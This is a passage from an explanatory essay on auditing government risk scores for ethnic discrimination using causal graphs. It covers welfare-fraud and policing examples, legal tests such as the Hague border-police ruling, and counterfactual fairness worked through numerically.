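Five variables form ten pairs, and the draft graph has arrows for six of them. Anyone who can read the formula can confirm two of the four missing arrows, because neither ethnicity nor an earlier check is an input. The other two are claims about the office. The first is that officials who know about a person's foreign income do not also react to ethnicity when they choose whom to check. The second is that people with the same foreign income and the same history of checks are equally likely to have a recorded violation, whatever their ethnicity.

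Leaving an arrow out of a causal graph is a stronger claim than drawing one, because a drawn arrow allows for a direct effect of any size, even one close to zero, while leaving it out means assuming there is none. An omitted arrow can also determine the result of an audit. Kareem and Çeliktaş created 10,000 artificial loan applicants with a built-in penalty for women, then calculated the share whose decision would change if their gender changed, counting only effects through forbidden pathways.

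| Graph used in the audit | Share of decisions that would change |
|---|---|
| Correct graph | 0.430 |
| Arrow from gender to the decision left out | 0.012 |
| One false arrow added | 0.445 |

With one arrow left out of the graph, the audit missed the discrimination. Comparing approval rates would still have revealed a problem, because the simulated lender approved 45.0 per cent of men and 16.3 per cent of women. This is a good reason to report group measures alongside any causal analysis. Valério, Zerva and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Fairness with Graph Uncertainty*, found something similar in artificial data with two inputs. When they forbade the arrow from the protected characteristic to one of the inputs, the share of negative predictions that would change with a person's group fell from nearly 60 per cent to less than 1 per cent.

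Starting with an arrow from ethnicity to every later variable, and asking experts for a reason to delete each one, is safer than asking them to list the effects they know. In a graph drawn from such a list, a missing arrow may mean only that nobody considered the pair. Lin and colleagues note that deleting arrows is more informative in theory, since each deletion represents an independence, but that experts find listing known effects easier. An assessor can use deletion for arrows that start at ethnicity and listing for the rest. Extra arrows make a graph harder to test, however, and a graph with every possible arrow implies no independences, so no data could contradict it.

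### Testing and revising the graph

To find the independences that a graph implies, an assessor traces every path between two variables, whichever way the arrows point. If a path runs through a chain (ethnicity → foreign income → earlier check) or a common cause, holding the middle variable fixed blocks it. A common effect, where two arrows meet, already blocks the path, and holding it fixed opens the path. In the draft, the paths from ethnicity to an earlier check run through foreign income or through common effects such as a past violation. Among people with the same foreign income, ethnicity should therefore be unrelated to earlier checks:

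```
P(check | foreign income, ethnicity) = P(check | foreign income)
```

The office can test this on its records if it has data on ethnicity. The top row of this table covers the 7,000 recipients with foreign income, and the rows below divide them by household type.

| Recipients with foreign income | First group: checked earlier | Second group: checked earlier |
|---|---|---|
| All | 200 of 1,000 (20%) | 2,100 of 6,000 (35%) |
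| Multi-generational household | 125 of 250 (50%) | 1,875 of 3,750 (50%) |
| Other household | 75 of 750 (10%) | 225 of 2,250 (10%) |

The top row contradicts the draft, because 20 and 35 per cent are too far apart to be chance. Officials may be reacting to names, in which case the graph needs an arrow from ethnicity to the check. They may be using information the graph leaves out. The foreign-income field may also be too coarse, because it records a small German pension and rent from a house in Morocco the same way.

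In this example, a caseworker explains that colleagues often check addresses where several generations live together. When the assessor compares recipients with the same household type, the difference in check rates between ethnic groups disappears. The graph therefore needs a pathway from ethnicity through household type to the check, but still no direct arrow from ethnicity to the check. The next step is to decide whether several generations living together is a good reason for a check.

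A graph of DUO's checks on students would have failed this test if it had shown students' background affecting the manual choice of whom to check only through the risk category. Among students with the same high-risk label, employees chose those with a non-European background far more often than those of Dutch origin. Helwegen and colleagues first treated age as unrelated to ethnicity in their graph, but moved it when the data contradicted this.

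The assessor should then ask which unrecorded causes two variables might share. A recipient who falls ill may move in with relatives and also forget to report a change in income. Illness is then an unmeasured confounder, an unrecorded common cause of two variables in the graph. The revised graph is:

```
ethnicity            → foreign income, household type
foreign income       → earlier check, past violation, score
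household type       → earlier check, past violation
illness (unrecorded) → household type, past violation
earlier check        → past violation
past violation       → score
```

Ethnicity now has five pathways to the score. Two go through foreign income and then a past violation, with or without an earlier check in between. Two more follow the same steps but start with household type instead of foreign income. The fifth goes through foreign income directly to the score.

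Illness also prevents the office from using these records to test whether the graph should have an arrow from ethnicity to past violations. Both ethnicity and illness affect household type, so they become related among people in the same type of household. For example, if living with grandparents is customary in the second group, members of the first group who live with theirs are more likely to do so because they are ill. Ill people also forget to report more often, so violation rates could differ between groups within a household type even if ethnicity had no direct effect. The decision to leave out the arrow therefore depends on the experts' judgment.

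Pijpers and Boeters stress that data can contradict a causal graph but cannot validate it, and several graphs often imply the same independences. Leaving out an arrow can be a strong assumption. Their simplified graph of school selection has no arrow between a family's social and economic status and a child's language level, which implies that the two are unrelated among children of the same ethnicity. This seems doubtful, since they also cite research that better-educated parents can give their children more help with learning.

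### A policing graph

Valério and colleagues provide a simple starting point for police data. In their analysis of COMPAS, an American score for reoffending, they put race, age and sex in a first tier and juvenile offences, prior convictions and the current charge in a second. They did not allow arrows from the second tier to the first, which gets the time order right but doesn't show how an offence enters the record.

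A police planner could add that patrols go to certain neighbourhoods, and a social scientist that income affects where people live. Offending itself also belongs in the graph, although nobody has a complete record of it. Leaving out age and sex for readability, the draft becomes:

```
ethnicity              → income, neighbourhood, recorded offences
income                 → neighbourhood, offending
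neighbourhood          → patrols
patrols                → recorded offences
offending (unrecorded) → recorded offences
recorded offences      → score
```

The planner may point out that recorded offences also determine next year's patrols. Adding an arrow from recorded offences back to patrols would create a loop, which a causal graph cannot contain. Giving each year its own variables avoids this, because recorded offences in 2025 then affect patrols in 2026, which affect recorded offences in 2026.

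The most disputed arrow is probably the one from ethnicity to recorded offences, which represents officers treating people differently for the same behaviour. A police representative who wants to delete it is claiming that people from the same neighbourhood who offend equally often are equally likely to end up in the records, whatever their ethnicity. Police data cannot test that claim, because they don't contain undetected offences. Surveys that ask people about their own offending can help. Controle Alt Delete compared such answers with who becomes a suspect, and its results are a reason to keep the arrow.

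The draft has no arrow from ethnicity to offending, which implies that ethnicity affects offending only through income. Some participants may prefer to leave the arrow out because they find it offensive. But a direct arrow means only that an effect runs through something outside the graph, such as schooling. It doesn't mean that any ethnic group is by nature more likely to offend. The participants can add the arrow or put schooling in the graph.

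### Why ethnicity comes first

Ethnicity is a root in both graphs, meaning that no arrows point into it, because the births that determine a person's migration background come before everything else in the file. Helwegen and colleagues also treat ethnicity as a root, and advise treating a cause of it, such as the mother's ethnicity, as part of the protected characteristic.

The main assumption is that ethnicity shares no causes with the other variables, but migration can violate it. If a recruitment scheme brought in factory workers with little schooling, their children's lower incomes partly reflect whom the scheme selected. An analysis that treats ethnicity as a root of the graph would attribute the whole difference to ethnicity.

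Ethnicity and illness can also be related within the welfare file even if they are unrelated in the population. If employers turn away healthy applicants from the second group, more healthy people from that group will end up on welfare, and recipients from the first group will more often be ill than recipients from the second.

Finally, the root position suits a register category better than it suits an official's impression of someone's ethnicity. An official may form that impression from a surname or address, so those fields would have arrows into perceived ethnicity. (Whether ethnicity can be a cause at all is a deeper objection, which belongs with the limits of the method.)

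### Graphs learned from data

Computer programs can also propose graphs. Some look for independences in the data and remove arrows accordingly. Others score candidate graphs on how well and how simply they fit, and search for the best one. Ten variables allow about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible graphs. Data alone often cannot settle the direction of an arrow. For example, the chain A → B → C, the reversed chain and the graph in which B causes both A and C all imply that A and C are independent once B is fixed.

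Zanna and colleagues ran three such algorithms on the same American census data, which record whether people earned more than $50,000.

- PC found a direct arrow from sex to salary and several indirect pathways, including some through marital status and working hours.
- GES also found a direct arrow from sex, but no pathway from race to salary.
- FCI, which allows for hidden common causes, found only one pathway whose direction it could fully settle, from marital status to salary.

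An auditor who had used only GES could have reported that race does not affect salary, when GES had only failed to find such a pathway with these variables and assumptions. The data contain nothing about discrimination by employers or inherited wealth, so no algorithm could have included them in a graph. Zanna and colleagues claim that none of the three graphs can support a firm conclusion on its own, though they do not claim that all three are equally credible.

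Valério and colleagues measured how much rough expert constraints reduce this uncertainty. They drew 100 random resamples of the COMPAS data, ran an algorithm on each and counted how often each arrow appeared. Their uncertainty score is 0 if each arrow is always present or always absent, and 1 if each appears half the time.

| COMPAS data | No constraints | With the two-tier order |
|---|---|---|
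| Graphs found | 1,061 | 352 |
| Uncertainty, whole graph | 0.588 | 0.262 |
| Uncertainty, race and the variables it affects | 0.259 | 0.329 |

The constraints made the graph more certain overall but less certain around race, which is the part that matters for an audit. When uncertainty also rose in the census data, Valério and colleagues explained that the constraints had ruled out unrealistic arrows that the algorithm had drawn with confidence. Elsewhere they suggest that rising uncertainty means the data do not support a constraint. That cannot be right when a constraint reflects a true time order, because a conviction cannot change anyone's age. Other constraints are more doubtful. For example, Valério and colleagues also forbade any arrow between race and age, which would have been wrong in the Dutch welfare data.

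In the audit, changing a white defendant's race to Black flipped between 27 and 42 per cent of predictions from "will not reoffend" to "will reoffend", depending on the type of model, even though race was not an input. These figures barely varied across the graphs. But the algorithm assumes that there are no hidden common causes and no selection in who enters the data, and arrest records probably violate both assumptions. All the graphs share these assumptions, so the small variation in the figures doesn't show how wrong they could be if the assumptions are false.

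### When experts hold rival graphs

Sometimes two defensible graphs remain. Álvarez (2026), in *Implementing Causal Perception*, simulated two credit officers who assessed the same 300 German loan applicants. The officers' graphs were identical except that only one had an arrow from gender to credit risk.

| | With the arrow | Without the arrow |
|---|---|---|
| Women approved | 24% | 43.8% |
| Men approved | 83.3% | 60.8% |
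| Gap (percentage points) | −59.4 | −17.0 |
| Quality of ranking (0.5 is a coin toss) | 0.563 | 0.555 |

The officers disagreed on 65 of the 300 applicants (21.7 per cent). Both models predicted only slightly better than chance, and their accuracy was too similar to show whose graph was better. Álvarez opposes merging rival graphs because this treats the disagreement as noise. For a government score, it makes sense to repeat the analysis with each defensible graph and report all the results. The time order of events or a failed independence test can rule out a graph, even one drawn by a senior official.

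*CKH* (2022) proposes combining sources by treating experts, published studies and algorithms as separate raters of each arrow and measuring how far they agree. For most government scores, the expert graph should come first, because people can describe hidden causes and selective checking that the data do not contain. The expert graph is defensible if the variables are few enough to discuss, every deletion has a reason and outsiders took part. Outsiders are needed because an agency that draws the graph alone has an interest in leaving out arrows that would embarrass it.

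A graph learned from data is most useful for challenging the experts' graph, especially if the office has a large sample of random checks and runs several algorithms. It is a poor basis for clearing a score if the data come only from people officials chose to check. An incomplete graph can still help. *Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (2022) builds predictions only on variables that the protected characteristic does not influence. An assessor can sometimes identify these variables without knowing the direction of every arrow.

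Zanna and colleagues propose recording the outcome on a "causal card", which lists the claim, the graphs considered, the assumptions and omissions, how far the finding holds under alternatives, its status and the agency's response. They have not tested whether officials would use such cards well. Kareem and Çeliktaş propose that an institution publish a version of its graph before using the model and attach a digital fingerprint of that version to each decision, so that nobody can quietly redraw the graph after a complaint. A card for the welfare office might read as follows.

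| Entry | Welfare office |
|---|---|
| Claim | Ethnicity affects earlier checks only through foreign income and household type. |
| Evidence | Among recipients with foreign income, check rates are equal across groups within each household type. |
| Omissions | Illness, reading ability and the country the income comes from |
| Dissent | A recipients' representative says that caseworkers react to surnames. |
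| Status | Depends on household type having been recorded before the check |
| Response | Inspect the date of each household entry, and have a second official select from files without names. |

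## Deciding which pathways are legitimate

The revised graph for the welfare office has five pathways from ethnicity to the score, all through foreign income or household type. The people who drew the graph could agree on every arrow and still disagree about whether the office discriminates, because an arrow shows only that one thing affects another. Someone still has to judge whether the office may allow that effect to influence the score.

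### Resolving variables

In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) showed how to mark this judgment in the graph. They call a variable resolving if the protected characteristic influences it in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. In the Berkeley admissions case, someone who thinks the choice of department is up to the applicant would treat it as a resolving variable. A score has "unresolved discrimination" if any pathway from the protected characteristic reaches it without passing through a resolving variable.

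The result depends heavily on the list of resolving variables. If the list is empty, every pathway from ethnicity to the score counts as discriminatory. If it contains only the true outcome, ethnicity is allowed to affect the score only by affecting whether people break the rule.

Even when everyone agrees on the list of resolving variables, data cannot show whether a person's group affects the score only by approved routes. Kilbertus and colleagues proved this by constructing two systems that produce identical records and scores. In one, the score equals a resolving variable. In the other, the score adds the person's group to a different variable, and the sum always equals the resolving variable. Only the second system lets the group affect the score by an unapproved route, but an auditor who sees only the records cannot tell which system produced them.

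Assessors also need a rule for variables that nobody has discussed. Kilbertus and colleagues describe a sceptic viewpoint, in which every pathway is a problem unless a resolving variable justifies it, and a benevolent viewpoint, in which every pathway is acceptable unless it passes through a variable that people have marked as a proxy. The sceptic viewpoint is the better default for a government score because it is closer to European discrimination law, under which an agency has to defend itself once a claimant has established facts that suggest discrimination.

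Labelling whole variables can be too crude. Suppose the office declares past violations resolving. Four of its five pathways pass through a past violation, so the office would approve all four at once. Two of those also pass through an earlier check, and officials checked multi-generational households far more often than others. The office would therefore approve the effects of this selective checking along with the effects of people's own violations. Kilbertus and colleagues accept that judging each pathway would be more thorough but call it tedious. With only five pathways, the office could manage it.

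Helwegen and colleagues had to make such a list for their study of Dutch welfare data. They treated a partner's problem debts, involvement in crime and repeat offending as resolving, but not foreign income, household type or education. Their general reason was that resolving variables are often closely related to the outcome. They stressed that they made these choices only for research and that the choices reflected nobody's real opinion. An agency that wants to use a score needs better reasons, and four standards are common in the debate.

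### The person's own conduct

One standard admits a variable if it reflects what the person did. Under this standard, a risk score could include a benefit recipient's conviction for hiding a job, because the recipient could have avoided the offence and it gives the benefits office a reason to check again. The score could not include the fact that a recipient was born in Morocco, which is outside that person's control.

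But lawful conduct can be closely tied to ethnicity. The Dutch tax authority treated donating to a mosque, which is conduct, as a sign of possible fraud. The standard therefore has to be limited to conduct that breaks a relevant rule. In *Causal Equal Protection as Algorithmic Fairness*, Di Bello, Cangiotti and Loi (2024) imagine people who avoid the "rat race" for cultural reasons and so have lower incomes. They doubt that free choice would make it fair to hold a low income against them in a criminal trial.

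A police record is harder still, because it mixes conduct with police attention. Suppose 200 people commit an offence in each of two groups of 1,000. Police catch 10 per cent of the offenders in one group and 50 per cent in the other, so 20 people in the first group and 100 in the second get a record. Each record reflects a real offence and so passes the conduct standard, but the difference between the groups comes entirely from police attention. If an assessor treats the record as resolving, the score penalises the second group for having been watched more closely. Controle Alt Delete's comparison of self-reported offending with police suspicion fits this pattern.

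### Equal prediction in each group

Another standard allows a variable if it predicts violations equally well within each ethnic group. This would exclude a foreign-income flag that is only a proxy for membership in a heavily checked group.

Selective checking can still make a variable wrongly meet this standard if officials use that variable to decide whom to check. Suppose that 5 per cent of recipients with foreign income break the rules, whatever their household or ethnic group, and that checks always detect violations. Because officials checked half of the multi-generational households and a tenth of the others, the records show violations for 2.5 per cent of recipients in multi-generational households and 0.5 per cent of the rest. Household type then looks like a strong predictor in both ethnic groups, although random checks would show that it is unrelated to breaking the rules.

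Di Bello and colleagues propose a stricter principle, which they call causal equal protection. People who have done nothing wrong should not face different risks of a wrong decision because of their ethnicity or another socially important trait. For the welfare office, the principle requires

```
P(checked | do(group = first),  do(no violation))
  = P(checked | do(group = second), do(no violation))
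```

Here *do* means that the analyst sets a variable to a value in the model and cuts the arrows into it. This leaves only the effects of ethnicity that bypass actual violations. If ethnicity is why the second group more often has foreign income, the two probabilities equal the selection rates in the earlier example, 5.6 and 13.6 per cent, so the score fails no matter how well the flag predicts violations.

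The principle is less strict about what Di Bello and colleagues call diagnostic evidence, which is evidence that the violation itself produces. An example is a mismatch between the wages a recipient declared and the wages the employer reported. People in one group may have more mismatches because they break the rule more often, but then the effect of group membership passes through the violation. Foreign income is predictive evidence, because it exists before any violation and whether or not one occurs. Diagnostic evidence can also be biased. Di Bello and colleagues imagine truthful witnesses who are willing to testify only against Black people, and a welfare office would have the same problem if neighbours sent accurate tips only about migrant families.

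Few risk scores could meet this requirement, since most of their inputs are predictive. Di Bello and colleagues developed it for criminal trials and leave open how far it applies elsewhere. A letter asking for a bank statement does much less harm than a wrongful conviction, though a stopped payment or a home visit is not trivial. Di Bello and colleagues would also allow a court to weigh the same testimony differently by race to cancel an uneven risk. A European agency that adjusted scores by ethnicity in this way would probably face a claim of direct discrimination.

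### Injustice in a variable's history

A variable can be accurate and still be the result of an earlier wrong. Hellman (2020), in *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, argues that decision-makers have a reason not to make such wrongs worse. An actor compounds an injustice by using it, or its immediate effects, as a reason for a decision that adds to the victim's harm. In one of her examples, a life insurer charges a woman more because her partner's abuse raises her risk of dying. The higher price accurately reflects her risk, but it adds a financial loss to the harm the abuse has already done.

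This argument is strongest where the state itself committed the wrong. If a score counts a debt from the childcare benefits scandal against a family, the government is using the result of its own mistreatment as evidence. Hellman allows that an insurer who ignored abuse when setting prices might lose customers to competitors, so a law may be needed to make all insurers ignore it. That reason doesn't apply to a welfare office, which has no competitors.

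Hellman claims only that compounding an injustice counts against a decision, and that other reasons can outweigh it. One of her examples is leaving an abusive partner who was himself a victim of abuse. She also thinks a decision-maker needs only good grounds for believing that injustice caused a correlation, not proof, and that the reason against the decision gets stronger the more likely this is.

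If the argument is used to filter variables, it excludes too many. In Hellman's own example, a man suffered job discrimination that may also have affected his credit history, health and marriage. Discrimination may have affected almost everything in a poor family's file, including variables the office needs to calculate the benefit.

Hellman's argument can also exclude too little. A foreign pension usually results from having worked abroad, which is no injustice, so the argument gives little protection to pensioners whom the office checks repeatedly because they have one. In *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, Eidelson (2021) argues that how a disadvantage arose matters less than its consequences. When disadvantage follows ethnic lines, it feeds stereotypes, and people who expect exclusion adapt to it in ways that confirm the stereotype. On this view,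 a decision that deepens the pattern is objectionable even if it is accurate and the pattern arose innocently. Eidelson separately gives weight to sparing people who are already badly off from further harm.

Eidelson's approach doesn't always favour removing a variable. He gives the example of a bank that relaxes its mortgage criteria and lends to more Black applicants, many of whom then lose their homes. Similarly, an early check might spare a recipient a much larger repayment claim three years later, depending on how the office treats the people it checks.

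In *Evidence Without Injustice*, Loi, Di Bello and Cangiotti (2025) judge the link between a variable and the outcome rather than the variable itself. They suggest that an assessor identify the mechanism that makes the evidence informative, decide whether that mechanism is part of an injustice, and imagine a similar society without the injustice. The evidence passes if it would still be informative there. Footage of crimes from evenly placed cameras passes. Crime records used to predict future crime in a segregated neighbourhood fail, because without segregation and disinvestment crime would probably not cluster there. Crime records can pass when used to predict crime at a busy station, where crowds attract pickpockets.

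Whether they accept prior offences as evidence depends on why those offences predict new ones. They reject the evidence if the unjust pressures behind the earlier offences still push the person towards crime, and they doubt it further because unequal policing affects who is arrested and convicted. They also reject the use of postcodes to predict creditworthiness.

Loi and colleagues' test can allow a variable that Hellman would hesitate to use. If diabetes makes a drug less effective, doctors may, under the test, use diabetes to predict who will benefit, even if poverty made it more common in some groups, because the biological link would exist even in a just society. By contrast, unstable housing predicts poor results partly because patients miss appointments, which a hospital can address by helping with transport or housing.

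Because of this, they distinguish punitive from supportive uses. Evidence that fails the test calls for caution when officials want to punish people, but it can strengthen the case for helping them. For instance, if an office knows that people who read Dutch poorly make more mistakes, it could offer them an interpreter instead of sending an investigator.

The weak point of this approach is that it depends on imagining a just society. Loi and colleagues reply that assessors need only be reasonably confident about what that society would look like, which seems right for a camera or a fingerprint. It is much less clear what a just society would look like for a family split between two countries, or which of the family's difficulties with Dutch forms would remain.

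### Necessity and the legal test

The fourth standard admits a variable if the agency needs it for a lawful aim. Its advantage is that agencies can test it and courts already apply it. In European law, an agency can defend a neutral rule that disadvantages an ethnic group if the rule passes a four-step test.

1. **Legitimate aim.** Paying benefits only to people who are entitled to them qualifies. Saving money is not enough on its own.
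2. **Suitability.** The rule must help to achieve the aim. If random checks find violations equally often among people with and without foreign income, selecting by foreign income fails here.
3. **Necessity.** No less harmful method may work as well. The citizenship indicator in the Dutch childcare model failed here, because a more precise and less intrusive one was possible.
4. **Proportionality.** The harm to the group must not be excessive compared with the benefit, even if no better method exists.

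The Court of Justice of the EU showed how these steps work in its *CHEZ* judgment on the Bulgarian electricity meters. The company's aim of preventing tampering was legitimate, but the Court told the Bulgarian judges to consider whether less restrictive means existed. Even without such means, the practice would fail if it did too much harm to residents' interest in reading their meters and receiving electricity without stigma. A risk score that sends inspectors to an entire neighbourhood raises the same problem, since most of the people it affects have done nothing wrong.

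The necessity test also has a serious weakness, because the agency sets the aim. An input the American tax authority needs to find overclaimed credits may be useless for finding the largest sums of underreported tax. So a court or auditor should examine the choice of aim as well as the input.

Using ethnicity itself is much harder to justify. In *Timishev v. Russia* (2005), the European Court of Human Rights held that a state cannot justify different treatment that rests exclusively or to a decisive extent on ethnic origin. The ruling left room to argue that ethnicity is not decisive when officials combine it with other indicators, and the Dutch border police made that argument.

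### The Hague ruling and its reach

The border police, the Koninklijke Marechaussee, check travellers from neighbouring countries to find illegal residents and cross-border crime early. In 2020 the government told the Tweede Kamer that using ethnicity as one indicator in the police's risk profiles was proportionate. In their appeal, claimants led by Amnesty International (2022) argued that the police used categories such as Nigerian money smugglers, which led officers to watch people who looked as if they came from those countries.

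In 2021 a district court sided with the state, reasoning that officers always used ethnicity together with features such as age, route and travelling companions, and that random checks would be much less effective. This judgment is the hardest counterexample to the necessity standard, because the court found it necessary to select people partly by ethnic appearance.

The appeal court, Gerechtshof Den Haag (2023), reversed that judgment on 14 February 2023. According to a memo by the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (2023), the court held that an ethnic feature is always decisive when officers use it to select someone, even if the selection rests on several indicators. If other courts adopt this reasoning, an agency cannot make ethnicity acceptable as an input to a risk score by giving it a small weight among fifty others.

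The same day, the state secretary promised the Tweede Kamer to carry out the ruling in full, and the government did not appeal to the Supreme Court. But it read the ruling narrowly. According to the ministry's memo, officers on trains, roads and waterways check everyone in a chosen carriage, vehicle or vessel, so they don't select individuals. This is a weak argument for cars, since an officer can often see who is inside before choosing which car to check. The government also held that the ruling did not affect data-driven profiling more broadly, according to NL Times' *Commission cites discrimination risks in data-driven fraud profiling, urges a halt* (2026).

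Amnesty International (2024) disputes this reading. According to the government's summary for the Tweede Kamer, Amnesty objects that the cabinet wrongly suggests officials could still use ethnicity together with other indicators in law-enforcement checks if they met a strict test of justification. Amnesty considers such selection always discriminatory. Amnesty has the better argument where a profile includes ethnicity, because the appeal court's reasoning about combined indicators is not specific to borders. The government has a stronger case on scores that leave ethnicity out, because the ruling concerned officers who used ethnic appearance and doesn't settle which indirect pathways are acceptable.

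Later European judgments have made it harder for states to avoid the question. In *Wa Baile v. Switzerland* (2024), the European Court of Human Rights ruled against Switzerland over an identity check of a Black man at Zurich station, partly because Swiss courts had not properly examined whether discrimination played a part. The EU Court of Justice's December 2025 judgment on Danish housing puts more pressure on agencies that use broad categories such as "non-Western".

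The United States has moved in the opposite direction. An executive order of April 2025, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing rules against disparate impact, the American term for indirect discrimination. In December 2025 the Justice Department repealed its own disparate-impact regulations for federally funded programmes. Individuals had relied on the government to enforce those regulations because a 2001 Supreme Court decision prevented them from suing. Some protections, notably for employment, remain in statutes, which an executive order cannot repeal.

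A pathway can therefore become easier to defend in law even if the score works the same way. Older American case law would have supported a stricter view. In a 1969 case about a seniority system that kept Black workers out of better-paid jobs, a court allowed employers to continue the effects of past discrimination only as far as safety and efficiency required. Hellman (2017) builds on that case in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*.

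### Six disputed variables

The standards give different verdicts on the variables that a welfare-fraud score might use.

| Variable | The person's own conduct? | Would the link survive without injustice? | Necessary for choosing whom to check? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Police record | Partly, mixed with police attention | Doubtful | Rarely, except for past benefit fraud |
| Partner's debt | No | Depends on how the debt arose | Unlikely |
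| Foreign income | No, though hiding it is | Probably | Possibly, if the office asks everyone about it |
| Household type | Partly | Partly | Unproven |
| Neighbourhood | Rarely | Usually not | Unlikely |
| Language | No | Partly | Unlikely, though useful for offering help |

The table does not show whether each variable predicts equally well in every group, because an office would need random checks to find out. It also omits causal equal protection, because all six variables would generally fail that test if ethnicity affects them and officials use them before there is any sign of a violation.

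Opinions differ most on foreign income and the police record. Helwegen and colleagues treated the police record, but not foreign income, as resolving, which makes sense if conduct matters most. Loi and colleagues' test would probably reverse this, because income from two countries is harder to report correctly in any society, whereas the link between a police record and fraud may depend on poverty and selective policing. Foreign income is also more closely connected to the benefit rule, since a recipient's other income affects the benefit. A conviction for benefit fraud is connected to the rule too, unlike an old drug offence, but it also depends on whom the office checked.

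The case for using a partner's debt is weak under nearly every standard, since the debt isn't the recipient's conduct and the government may have caused it. The argument for using it is that financial pressure could tempt a couple to hide income. An office would have to show that financial pressure has this effect and that offering debt counselling would not work as well.

Dutch social assistance is lower for adults who share a home, which justifies recording who lives at an address. This does not make a grandparent in the household a sign of fraud. Using neighbourhood raises a similar problem and could also give whole streets a bad reputation. Rotterdam has already acknowledged that its Dutch-language inputs were an unacceptable proxy, and Controle Alt Delete includes language among the criteria that make a check racial profiling.

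### Biased records and real inequality

Some of these disagreements are about facts and others are about values. Random checks can help settle the factual ones by showing whether a pattern in the data reflects biased records or real inequality, a distinction Helwegen and Braaksma draw. Hellman warns that better data cannot help with real inequality, because the data are already accurate.

In the example where random checks show that foreign income predicts violations, the office makes 1,920 checks and finds about 150 violations. Choosing the same number of people at random would give both groups an equal chance of a check, but would find only about 92. No statistic can determine whether treating the groups equally is worth missing about 58 more violations, because the answer depends on how much the public cares about the money, the innocent people the office checks and the standing of the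 second group.

Governments sometimes choose equality over accuracy. Helwegen and Braaksma point out that the law may require insurers to charge different groups the same premium even if their risks differ. They add that equal treatment might reduce the real inequality over time. Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Indirect Discrimination Is Not Necessarily Unjust*, objects that group averages ignore how benefits and harms fall within each group, while justice concerns individuals. For instance, an office that corrects for ethnicity might spare a well-off recipient in one group a check and add one for a poorer recipient in another. His objection is a good reason to look at who gains and loses within each group, but not to leave an unjustified pathway in place.

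### Who decides and what to write down

Developers should not make these choices alone, because they usually want the most accurate model. Helwegen and Braaksma suggest giving the decision to an elected person or body, such as a city councillor. Lawyers can rule out options that the law forbids, and experts can explain how each pathway works. A council or minister would then choose among the remaining options in public, after hearing from recipients. Helwegen and colleagues advise keeping politics out of the drawing of the causal graph, so that nobody deletes an arrow to avoid defending the pathway it represents.

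In practice this rarely happens. According to NL Times, the Staatscommissie tegen Discriminatie en Racisme complained in 2026 that political debate after a scandal tends to focus on the incident rather than on whether profiling is an appropriate method. A written decision for each pathway would at least give a council something specific to debate.

| Pathway to the score | Decision | Reason | What would change it |
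|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign income, directly | Use it to offer help, not to investigate | Reporting is difficult | Random checks that find deliberate concealment |
| Foreign income, past violation | Accept for intentional violations | Own conduct | A successful appeal |
| Foreign income, earlier check, past violation | Reject unless the office corrects for checking rates | Selective checking | Equal checking rates |
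| Household type, past violation | Accept for intentional violations | Own conduct | Evidence that investigators misjudge shared homes |
| Household type, earlier check, past violation | Reject unless the office corrects for checking rates | No evidence of higher risk | Random checks that show higher risk |

The record should also name who decided and who disagreed, list the alternatives they considered, and set a date for review. A new court ruling should trigger an earlier review. A change in the score's purpose should too, because a pathway that is acceptable when the score is used to choose who gets a reminder may be unacceptable when it is used to choose who gets investigated.

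If decision-makers see how much accuracy each option sacrifices before they give their reasons, they may choose the one that sacrifices least and then find a principle to justify it. But they cannot judge proportionality without knowing how large the effects are. They can therefore record provisional decisions and their reasons first, then look at the estimates and explain any change.

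## Estimating the effect along each pathway

The welfare office has provisionally decided which pathways from ethnicity to its score are acceptable, but it doesn't yet know how much the rejected pathways add to someone's score. To find out, an analyst turns the causal graph into equations and estimates the strength of each arrow.

In a small invented example, A is a person's ethnic group (0 for the first group, 1 for the second), X is their foreign income and R is their police record, with X and R each measured on a numerical scale.

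```
X     = A + u
R     = 0.5A + 0.5X + v
score = 2A + 3X + 4R
```

The terms u and v stand for everything else that affects a person's foreign income and police record. Belonging to the second group raises X by 1 and raises R both directly and through X.

### Counterfactual fairness

A member of the second group might ask what their score would have been if they had belonged to the first. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, built a definition of fairness on this question. A score Ŷ is counterfactually fair if, for every person and every possible score y,

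```
P(Ŷ(A ← a) = y | A = a, file = x) = P(Ŷ(A ← a′) = y | A = a, file = x)
```

Ŷ(A ← a′) is the score the person would get if the analyst set their group to a′ and let the change work through everything that group membership affects. The part after the bar describes the person, who actually belongs to group a and has file x. The equation requires this person to have the same chance of each score whichever group the analyst sets.

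Take someone with A = 1, X = 3 and R = 4, whose score is 27. The calculation has three steps.

1. Abduction: work out the person's background from the file. Since X = A + u, u must be 2, and the equation for R makes v equal to 2 as well.
2. Action: set A to 0.
3. Prediction: recalculate everything that depends on A. X falls to 2, R to 3 and the score to 18.

The score drops by 9 points, so it is not counterfactually fair. The difference would be much smaller if we compared this person with a member of the first group who has the same file (X = 3 and R = 4). That member scores 25. But they must have a different background (u = 3 and v = 2.5) to have the same file, so the comparison is between two different people.

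A score is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that ethnicity does not affect. A welfare file contains few of these, so the analyst has to estimate background terms such as u and v and use them as inputs instead. Deleting the ethnicity field can make this harder. In one of Kusner and colleagues' examples, aggressive drivers have more accidents and like red cars. Members of one race also like red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else, so an insurer that considers only colour will overcharge them. A linear regression on both colour and race removes the part of the colour preference that comes from race, leaving a measure of aggressive driving. A government that copied this would have to use everyone's ethnicity as an input to cancel its influence, which carries legal risks.

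Kusner and colleagues tried the approach on 21,790 American law students, predicting first-year grades from earlier grades and an entrance exam. They measured the typical size of the prediction error.

| Model | Error |
|---|---|
| All inputs, including race and sex | 0.873 |
| Race and sex left out | 0.894 |
| Estimated "knowledge" only | 0.929 |
| Parts of the exam and grades that race and sex do not explain | 0.918 |

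The last two models are counterfactually fair if their assumptions hold. The more accurate of the two needs the stronger assumption, that race and sex shift each result by a fixed amount. Data cannot fully verify the models' equations, because infinitely many others fit the same observations.

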